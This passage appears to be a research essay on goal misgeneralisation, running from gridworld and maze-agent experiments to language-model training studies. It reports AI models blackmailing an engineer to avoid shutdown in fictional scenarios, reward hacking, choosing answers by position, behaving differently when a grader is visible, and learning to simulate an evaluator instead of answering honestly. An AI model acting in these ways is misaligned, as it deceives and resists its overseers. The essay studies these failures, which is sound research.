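p_agt(τ) = Σ η_agt(R) × p_agt(τ | R), summed over reward functions R

p_dev(τ) = Σ η_dev(d) × p_dev(τ | d), summed over devices d

The first line takes every reward function R that the system might be pursuing, multiplies its prior plausibility η_agt(R) by the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce this path, and adds up the results. The second line does the same for fixed rules. If the observer thought an agent and a device equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

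p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues formally define a policy's goal as having misgeneralised if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev, on average, over the paths it takes there.

The test used a gridworld of 20 × 20 cells, in which every accessible square was an equally plausible goal. An agent took a shortest path to its goal apart from random errors, and the calculation averaged over all error rates. A device's only input was the type of cell ahead of it in the direction of its last move. In the table, a lower score means a better explanation.

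| Path | Score as an agent (−log p_agt) | Score as a device (−log p_dev) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old place, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, after it has moved | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation correctly attributes the misgeneralising path to an agent and the capability failure to a device. The researchers generated both paths by hand, using a shortest-path rule for the misgeneralising one, so the result shows that the formula can detect goal-seeking when it is present. The researchers did not apply the formula to the networks they had trained on CoinRun or the mazes, and those networks might score differently.

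The figure of 0.0674 is also less informative than it looks, because the device explanation scored about 69, the same as random guessing among four directions for 50 steps (50 × ln 4). No simple rule explains the wandering path well, and the device explanation is preferred only because every goal explains the path slightly worse.

### What the priors contribute

Suppose a walker moves right along an empty corridor for 20 steps and reaches a dead end. The goal explanation requires the walker's goal to be the dead end, which is one of 400 squares, each with a prior of 1/400. The device explanation requires a rule that continues right when the cell ahead is empty, and a quarter of all possible rules do that. Both explanations predict every step equally well, so the device is about 100 times as probable and the walker has only a 1% chance of being an agent.

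Suppose the path to the dead end runs through a maze, turning left at some junctions and right at others that look the same. No rule about the cell ahead fits this path, but a single goal still explains all of it. Obstacles therefore give the goal explanation its advantage, and a researcher who simplifies an environment removes them, as the sceptic objects.

The answer also depends on which devices the observer allows. If the devices include every possible computer program, with shorter programs treated as more plausible, then one of them contains a planner. The length of that planner limits how much less plausible it is to call an agent a device. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs to prevent this, but almost anything might then look like an agent, so they suggest also making goals less plausible. They accept that agency, on their account, is relative to the observer.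 Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Shah and colleagues use a test that doesn't rely on priors. It requires that a system behave well in training but badly in the new situation, that it visibly keep its skills, and that its new behaviour be close to optimal for some non-trivial task. The test works for both language models and robots, and it doesn't require a list of every possible goal.

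The word "non-trivial" now replaces the priors, but Shah and colleagues don't define it. The corridor walker walks right perfectly, which presumably doesn't count as non-trivial, though running right past enemies and pits might. Their Monster Gridworld is also hard to judge by this test, because the agent trained on short episodes switched only partly from shields to apples once the monsters had gone. They place its goal in the middle of a spectrum and call it "collect apples and shields". A goal that vague excludes very little, and it isn't obvious what near-optimal behaviour would be.

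### A direction or a destination

In CoinRun, the sceptic has some evidence. The training algorithm, PPO, produces a policy, which picks the moves, and a value estimate, which predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

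They then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent went straight through and continued right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, whereas an agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back. In a typical episode, the value estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent had apparently learned a policy of moving right but a value estimate that favoured being at the wall.

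This mismatch does not make the policy aimless. The value estimate helps to train the policy but doesn't choose any moves, so there is no reason to treat it as the agent's real goal. The walk through the wall is stronger evidence against the agent having a goal, because it suggests that the agent is moving in a direction rather than toward a destination, which it could do without registering where anything is. Training episodes also ended at the coin, right beside the wall, so the agent had no experience of the space beyond and may have produced its most common move there.

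The CoinRun agent still does more than the corridor walker, since it has to time its jumps and avoid enemies. Nobody has tested whether a short list of rules could explain this network's behaviour as well as a goal does. CoinRun is strong evidence that an agent can stay skilled after a change that makes it miss its reward, but weaker evidence that the agent has a goal.

### Inside the maze network

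The behaviour of a mouse in a maze is harder to explain as habit, because the route to any place differs from maze to maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks from Maze I in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. They tested the network with the cheese outside that region, in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge.

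The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the others it generally headed for the corner, and in a few it reached neither. A formula based on three distances was right about the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to the fork and to the corner. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although an efficient planner would ignore it because walls block the direct route.

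Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represented the position of the cheese. Each layer outputs a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high values at the position of the cheese. To find out whether later layers used these channels, they replaced the values in them with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

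The researchers could also redirect the mouse by raising a single number, out of 32,768, at a chosen position in one channel. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and was less effective for places far from the route to the corner. Placing real cheese at the target worked better, so the network probably has other cheese-tracking parts that they didn't find.

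The best reply to the sceptic so far is that part of the network stores a target position, and when someone changes it, the mouse uses the same navigation skill to go somewhere else. If the mouse were following a fixed habit, there would be no stored position to change.

In a stricter check, the researchers replaced the cheese channels' activations with those from another maze with the cheese in the same place. If the channels encoded only the cheese's position, this should have made almost no difference to the mouse's choices. It changed the mouse's action probabilities by 0.88% on average, compared with 1.26% when the other maze had the cheese in a random place and about 0.6% for channels picked at random. The cheese channels therefore seem to carry other information too, though the researchers suspect that they had picked channels with an unusually large effect on behaviour.

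The other complication comes from attempts to strengthen and weaken the mouse's interest in cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding the equivalent difference for the corner attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. If these differences measured the strength of a desire, both adding and subtracting them should change the mouse's behaviour. Subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so it may change what the mouse perceives rather than what it pursues.

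### Two goals, or one goal and bad directions

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that its surroundings determine which one it pursues. Supporters of this reading add that going to the corner was never the best policy in this training setup, because the cheese was often a few squares away. They argue that if training had selected whatever earned the most reward, with inductive bias only breaking ties, it should have produced a mouse that always went to the cheese. Critics reply that hardly anyone thinks inductive bias only breaks ties. They also suspect that the mixed behaviour results from the narrow training region and would nearly disappear if the cheese appeared in more varied places. The results of Langosco and colleagues for larger regions support that second point.

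*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, an online study of the same network, suggests another reading. In a later layer, some channels signal a direction, including one for "go up". When this signal was strong and the cheese was in the training region, the cheese lay upwards in 99.5% of mazes and the mouse almost always went up. When the signal was strong and the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95% of mazes, but the cheese lay upwards in only 39%. In the rest, up was the way to the corner.

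The study then placed the cheese in the bottom right corner and switched the "up" channel off. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of 1,000 mazes, compared with 40% before. This confirms that the channel affects the mouse's moves, but it is weak evidence about goals. Going up rarely helps when the cheese is at the bottom, so weakening any upward tendency should improve the score.

If the signal means "the cheese is up", the mouse has the right goal and false information, like the medical AI that had a wrong belief about blood pressure. If it means "the cheese or the corner is up", the mouse has a mixed goal. The two meanings were equivalent in training, and the results of these experiments fit both. Under both behavioural definitions, a trip to the corner counts as goal misgeneralisation whichever meaning is correct, because the mouse travels competently to the wrong place.

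*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended this work to Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues had adapted for Keys and Chests. In the original game, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks before it can reach a gem. In a test maze without locks, it could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. The order looks like a habit, but the pursuit of each key does not, because the agent still found the keys when their positions changed between trials.

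Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in 94% of trials, so here too the intervention changed the target and the agent could still navigate. Unlike the maze network, which had cheese channels, this network had no separate channels for each key. According to the study, such interventions may exploit a mechanism the network doesn't normally use, so they are better evidence of what an agent can be made to pursue than of how it usually chooses.

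### Mixtures of goals

The maze network may be typical in having no single goal. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where they could explicitly tell the agent to pursue some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of goals, and the researchers often found the choice between them "inexplicable". They tentatively suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended instructions.

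Mixed goals cause trouble for both tests. The agent-and-device calculation can handle a mouse that goes to the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next, because it scores each path separately. It has more difficulty when the goal changes partway along a path. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that first approached one balloon and then turned towards another. Lower scores indicate a better fit, and the path scored 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal and 64.5 for a device, so the calculation favoured the device. When they allowed the agent to switch goals occasionally, its score fell to 30.3, which clearly favoured the agent. The version used by Langosco and colleagues doesn't allow switching, so it could misclassify a capable agent that changes goals as a device.

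Shah and colleagues' test has the opposite weakness. A mouse that divides its trips between cheese and corner is not close to optimal at reaching either. An observer can always invent a task such as "go to the cheese if it is near, otherwise to the corner", but with enough such conditions, any behaviour is optimal for some task. Such a goal explains something only if it predicts choices that the observer did not use to construct it. The three distances meet this requirement modestly. Brown and Young's maze agents meet it more convincingly, since a single set of scores for each agent predicted most of its held-out preferences.

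The same question can arise with a more capable agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model in gridworlds where it had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the model's behaviour. The model may have still had the goal of fetching the key, or the key may only have distracted it.

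### A tree that follows the wall

The decision-tree agent is a useful test of the definitions because anyone can read its entire policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* presents it as a case of goal misgeneralisation. The tree learned not to step into lava and to keep an empty space on its left, which makes it follow the wall. These rules lead to the goal on the fixed training map, but the agent got stuck when the researchers moved the goal and the lava.

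A stuck agent earns low reward, so it meets the first part of every definition, but it is hard to name another goal that it pursues competently. It stays out of the lava, but so would an agent that never moved, so this is a trivial task in Shah and colleagues' sense. "Follow the wall" is no better a candidate. Orseau and colleagues scored a very similar path, made by a system that turned whenever it faced a wall, and got 20.1 for a device and 45.6 for an agent. They comment that we may be tempted to say such a system wants to avoid walls, until we see how simple the rule is.

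The agent also trained on a single map, so it lacked the varied training that Langosco and colleagues require for goal misgeneralisation. Its failure on the altered maps is a capability failure. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that solved those maps, but this is not evidence that the original agent had a wrong goal, because varied training can fix either kind of failure.

### Which examples survive

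Simplifying an example makes it easier to identify the cause of the agent's behaviour, but also makes it more doubtful that the agent has a goal. In the two-door task, we can calculate exactly why the learner follows the proxy, but the learner has hardly any behaviour that a goal could explain. At the other extreme, the agent that followed a misleading partner through a three-dimensional world steered around obstacles to stay with it, which looks much more like pursuing a goal. However, it is much harder to say which features of that agent's network and training were responsible.

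Mazes with the cheese in one fixed corner meet both demands best. The cause is easy to isolate because researchers can move the cheese without changing anything else. The goal is credible because the mouse reaches the same place in mazes it has never seen, which a short list of moves could not achieve. The problem of mixtures is also smaller, since Mini and colleagues report that the networks from the two smallest training regions did not go after cheese outside the top right of the maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a better version, in which they controlled how often training separated the two goals and measured how well the mouse did on the proxy.

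Keys and Chests comes close, but nobody has managed to state its agent's goal precisely. The agent sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, which suggests that keys attracted it wherever they appeared. The causes in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld are clear, but the goals are vaguer. The two-weight learner and the decision tree do not meet the second demand.

The flight-booking assistant is smaller than any of these agents, but its goal is the least doubtful. The goal is written in the three weights it uses to score flights, and its inductive bias is in the code. A goal becomes doubtful because training has to produce both the skill and the aim in the same weights, and an observer has to separate them afterwards, rather than because the agent is small. The assistant avoids this problem only because a programmer wrote the part that maximises the score, so it doesn't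 show whether training alone would make such a small learner pursue a wrong goal.

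## Whether the toy results carry over to realistic training

The agents in the mazes and gridworlds started from random weights and learned everything from reward. A large language model starts reward training after pretraining to predict human text. The mouse's network had no representation of cheese until cheese earned it a reward, but a language model being trained to be honest has already processed many descriptions of honesty. Reward training therefore only has to connect the model's behaviour to the intended goal, not create that goal.

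The toy results may reflect only the weakness of small networks on narrow tasks. Alternatively, they may show a mechanism that persists at scale, because correct feedback can fit several goals however much text a model was trained on. Which interpretation is more convincing depends on which condition for goal misgeneralisation is being considered.

### Varied training

Large models easily meet Langosco and colleagues' first prerequisite, that skills carry over to new situations. In 2022, most attempts to build examples of goal misgeneralisation failed because the agents were not competent enough, which is largely no longer a problem. It is less clear that training now includes enough situations that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies.

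*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the models acted on their own with software tools, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the training meant to make them harmless had used one kind of situation, a conversation with a user and no tools, although the conversations covered many topics.

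The researchers considered three explanations for the behaviour: the safety training had encouraged it by mistake, other training had encouraged it, or the safety training had left a gap in which the models fell back on what they had learned from human text. They think the third is largely responsible, partly because further reward training made the behaviour rarer. They then added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the old conversations. Misbehaviour in the blackmail scenarios and similar tests fell noticeably faster, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools did not help answer them.

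Pretraining changes how a model behaves in situations it wasn't trained to handle. In these situations, a small agent does whatever its network happens to produce, whereas a language model can draw on a large body of human writing, including fiction about dangerous machines. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story. In one test, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

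### Proxies that nobody planted

In Shah and colleagues' Cultural Transmission example, an agent followed a misleading partner. This is the best evidence that usable proxies arise in training even when nobody puts them there deliberately. The developers wanted an agent that could learn from others, so they often gave it a partner that visited the coloured spheres in the right order, and they sometimes removed the partner partway through. The agent earned reward only for its own visits, and it learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone.

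Following the partner worked in training because every partner was an expert. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties.

The developers also trained the network to predict the partner's relative position, which probably made this proxy easier to learn. The prediction task did not reward following, but it encouraged the network to represent the partner prominently, much as extra copies of the dish strengthened the proxy in Cheese on a Dish. The developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn when to copy. As with CoinRun, the training setup was not built to produce the failure, but researchers chose a test that would expose it.

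Language models have many more proxies available. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming model that has learned to get people to click the "merge" button, which accepts its code, rather than to write code they want. The two goals call for the same behaviour as long as useful code is the best way to get the click. They also point out that many features stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them.

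The presence of a grader is an especially hard feature to vary. Reinforcement learning always involves one, while most real use doesn't, so "do well when someone is grading" fits every training episode. This matters mainly if a model can tell when it is being graded, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment.

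### Which goal a pretrained model learns

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, come closest to repeating the CoinRun experiment with language models. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward was correct for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained ten models from three families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then tested them on 135 new problems with the answers shuffled. For comparison, they also trained the same models on shuffled answers.

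Many of the smaller models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved about 67% of the test problems after training on shuffled answers. When the correct answer was always at A in training, it chose A 99% of the time and solved only 26%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. But size was not the only factor, because Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%.

Mishra and colleagues' claim that solving and choosing A earn identical reward in training holds only for a model that never makes a mistake. A model that solves 67% of the problems can raise its score to 100% by always choosing A, so optimisation favours the proxy. The learner's limitations also made a proxy more rewarding in Singh and colleagues' simulated evolution.

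This also suggests why larger models might be less likely to switch to A. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every attempt is correct, none scores above the average, so training moves the model towards A only on questions it sometimes gets wrong, and a better solver has fewer of those. The explanation is incomplete, since Llama 3.1-8B was a fairly good solver and still switched to A.

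The models that switched could often still do the maths. Another language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B reasoned to the correct answer and then chose a wrong option in 66% of the test problems. This is close to the maximum, because a model that always chooses A gets about three-quarters of shuffled questions wrong. A cruder check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%. Such checks work only if a model writes its reasoning down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

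The habit also spread beyond maths. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. On a single question offering a harmful act or honest work, it chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was B, so it was following the letter rather than preferring harm. "Choose A" is about as trivial as the corridor walker's rule of moving right, so this is strong evidence that a proxy can override a pretrained model's skill, but weak evidence that the model acquired a wrong goal.

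Other experiments show that what a model was trained on earlier can determine what it learns from the same later training data. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* describes an experiment in which Chloe Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. After the cheese training, the first copy leaned towards pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible art and fashion.

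The cheese statements favoured neither outcome. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept values from earlier training, but in this experiment the researchers chose the bias in advance and wrote it in plain language. Pretraining therefore lets designers influence which goal a model learns, though they can just as easily do so by accident.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a more extreme case. They first taught a small model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, because the reward had reinforced all of Alice's behaviour, including her refusals.

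In another version, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires knowing the correct answer. The result was similar, so the failure does not require a loss of skill. The researchers also built a model whose characters depended on the year attached to a task. After training on tasks from 2025, it still performed badly on tasks from 2026, and after training on 2026 tasks, it still performed badly on those from 2027, so continual training of such a model would always be a year late. Barzdukas and colleagues installed these characters deliberately, so they have shown that correct reward can select a badly generalising character, but not that ordinary pretraining produces one.

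### Cases that separate the goals

In the gridworlds, the share of levels that had to distinguish the intended goal from the proxy to prevent the failure ranged from about 1% to 10%. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for language models. Mishra and colleagues tested only the extreme in which the correct answer is always A. A natural and inexpensive next experiment would put the correct answer elsewhere in 0.1%, 1% or 10% of questions.

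The researchers also tested whether separating cases can correct the habit of choosing A. They trained the models that had learned it for another 200 steps with shuffled answers, so that "choose A" was wrong about three-quarters of the time. Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely on maths, where the share of its choices that did not match its reasoning fell from 66% to below 1%. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A for about 84% of the general-knowledge questions, no improvement on before. These figures are rough because there were only 50 questions, but they suggest that separating cases in one subject may not correct the same habit in another.

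Pretrained models may need fewer separating cases than the mouse did, because a single clear example could be enough if the model already represents the intended goal and only has to select it. But reward training strengthens what a model already does, so it has little to strengthen if the model almost never tries the intended behaviour. The two-weight learner had this problem, and pretraining doesn't remove it.

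### Whether the feedback is correct

Feedback for language models often comes from people or from models trained to imitate human judgements. This can make it hard to determine what the feedback was, as with InstructGPT's advice on robbing a grocery store.

The fine-tuning clearly taught InstructGPT to answer questions. When GPT-3, the model it was built from, received the same question about stealing, it only continued with more questions, such as how to get away with murder. The dispute is whether InstructGPT misapplied a habit learned from harmless questions, or whether its raters would have rewarded its advice on stealing.

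One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues therefore consider the case unresolved. If raters had been evenly split between harmful answers and polite refusals, the feedback on harmful questions would have favoured neither, and the habit learned from harmless questions could have determined how the model responded. That would not clearly be either goal misgeneralisation or reward misspecification.

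Friedl and colleagues prove that relying on an evaluator to train an AI to be honest causes a problem even when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. They count an AI as honest if it reports what it considers most probable, including about things its developers can't observe. Rewarding true answers looks like a promising way to train honesty, because a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent's honest answers are also true, but it requires an evaluator to judge which answers are true.

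In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an agent learns to predict the labels. It might learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does the second an evaluation simulator. They prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.
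- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may still produce the simulator.

Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code and misjudges ten that contain the same subtle bug. An honest agent that spots the bug agrees with 990 labels, while the simulator agrees with all 1,000. The simulator therefore earns more reward, which is reward misspecification. If the engineer judges all 1,000 correctly, both agents earn the maximum reward, and the second result follows by the same reasoning as Lemma 1. The simulator then fails on code whose bugs the engineer would miss.

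The standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation doesn't work here. Code separates the two goals only if the engineer would misjudge it, and in that case the engineer's feedback wrongly rewards the proxy. The developers could plant bugs and label them from their own knowledge. That would penalise an agent that simulates the unaided engineer, but not one that simulates whoever planted the bugs. Better evaluation reduces the number of cases in which the simulator does harm, but never fully separates it from the honest agent.

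The theorem doesn't determine how likely training is to produce the simulator. It also applies only to training that depends on an agent's behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues hope that methods for examining a model's internal workings could supply other feedback. Pretraining may not help much, because a model needs to represent both facts and people's mistaken beliefs about them to predict human text well.

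### When the trained behaviour is itself bad

The best-known evidence of surprising generalisation in language models comes from training on bad behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered without comment by code with a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

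Emergent misalignment is not a clean example of goal misgeneralisation, because the training answers were bad. The examples were wrong if the designer wanted secure code, and they were hardly evidence of good character even if the designer wanted insecure code. Betley and colleagues also distinguish the two failures, describing emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

Their controls still give some evidence about inductive bias. Training on the same insecure code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, perhaps for teaching. The researchers infer that the apparent intention behind the code matters as well as its content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the broadly harmful solution is more stable and more efficient. Experts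 surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad misalignment, so knowing that a bias exists is not enough to predict its direction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment without harmful training answers. Some of the same researchers trained a model to give birds their nineteenth-century names, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then behaved like a person of that century in general, saying, for instance, that a woman's place is in the home. The old bird names were the intended answers, and they fitted both "use old names for birds" and "be someone from the nineteenth century". This is closer to goal misgeneralisation than the insecure code is, though a nineteenth-century character is not obviously a goal.

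Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through loopholes instead of doing the task, can have similarly broad effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. Models that discovered the loopholes went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, according to the summary by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Golechha and colleagues followed up this work at the UK AI Security Institute. In the online discussion of their work, a reply conceded that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made some of the experiments hard to interpret.

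This training was more realistic than training on deliberately insecure programs, but its reward function wrongly rewarded exploiting loopholes. The cheating therefore scored well in training, which Langosco and colleagues treat as a sign of misspecification. To isolate goal misgeneralisation, researchers would need to close every loophole and see whether a wrong goal still appeared.

The spread is not always so broad. Astral Codex Ten also describes an Anthropic study from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It misbehaved on those tests too when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. The feedback was again faulty, but the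 model's dependence on a grader is informative because the presence of a grader is the kind of feature that stays fixed throughout reward training.

### How far good training spreads

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on blackmail and two similar kinds of misconduct. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, in which the AI always behaved well. They then rewrote the responses so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

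| Added training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in cases like the test | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of these, with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, although its training least resembled the test. The released models followed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

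Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating it alone. The test scores strongly support this. The audits are harder to interpret, because the largest set of test-like cases apparently included reasons too and still did not carry over. The advice examples also put the user, not the AI, in the dilemma, and their responses had been carefully rewritten. Without that rewriting, misbehaviour on the test was 19%. The reasons, the different situation and the better writing may all have contributed to the improvement.

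Training a model on good behaviour only in test-like cases is like training the maze agent with cheese in only a few familiar places. The model can do well in that training by learning to recognise the cases. Lindsey similarly writes that alignment training in general "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Other recent results are more encouraging. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks after OpenAI rewarded it for traits such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on measures of deception and reward hacking. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI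 agents devise training methods to reduce ten known alignment failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These findings do not contradict Lindsey's, because results can improve on average across many benchmarks while particular gaps remain. The failures that Chen and colleagues studied were also ones that existing benchmarks already measured, whereas goal misgeneralisation is most dangerous in situations that nobody thought to measure.

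### What each reading predicts

If the toy failures come from the weakness of small networks, they should become rarer as models grow, even when the training data stay equally ambiguous. Larger models should also need fewer examples that separate the intended goal from its proxy. The larger Qwen2.5 models fit this prediction, as does the generally good behaviour of today's models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

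If the toy results show a mechanism that persists at scale, failures should occur mainly when something that training held fixed changes, and they should continue as models improve. The blackmail scenarios fit this prediction because they differed from training in calling for independent action rather than conversation, not in being harder. Emergent misalignment also became more common as models became more capable, rising from almost none in weaker models to about 50% in GPT-4.1, but this evidence is indirect because the models were trained on faulty data.

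The first reading seems right about crude proxies such as the position of an answer. A capable model already represents the task well, and if it can do the task, relying on such a proxy improves its performance little. The reading is much less convincing for proxies that are human concepts, such as what an evaluator will approve. Pretraining teaches a model about these concepts at the same time as the intended goal, and a larger model should predict its evaluator more accurately.

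Researchers could test which reading is right by training models of several sizes with feedback that is always correct. One set of runs would use a crude proxy and the other an evaluator's opinion, and both would vary how often the proxy differs from the intended goal. The second set would need questions whose true answers the researchers know but the simulated evaluator does not. Under the first reading, the required share of cases where the proxy and the goal differ should fall with model size for both proxies, while under the second it should stay high for the evaluator's opinion.
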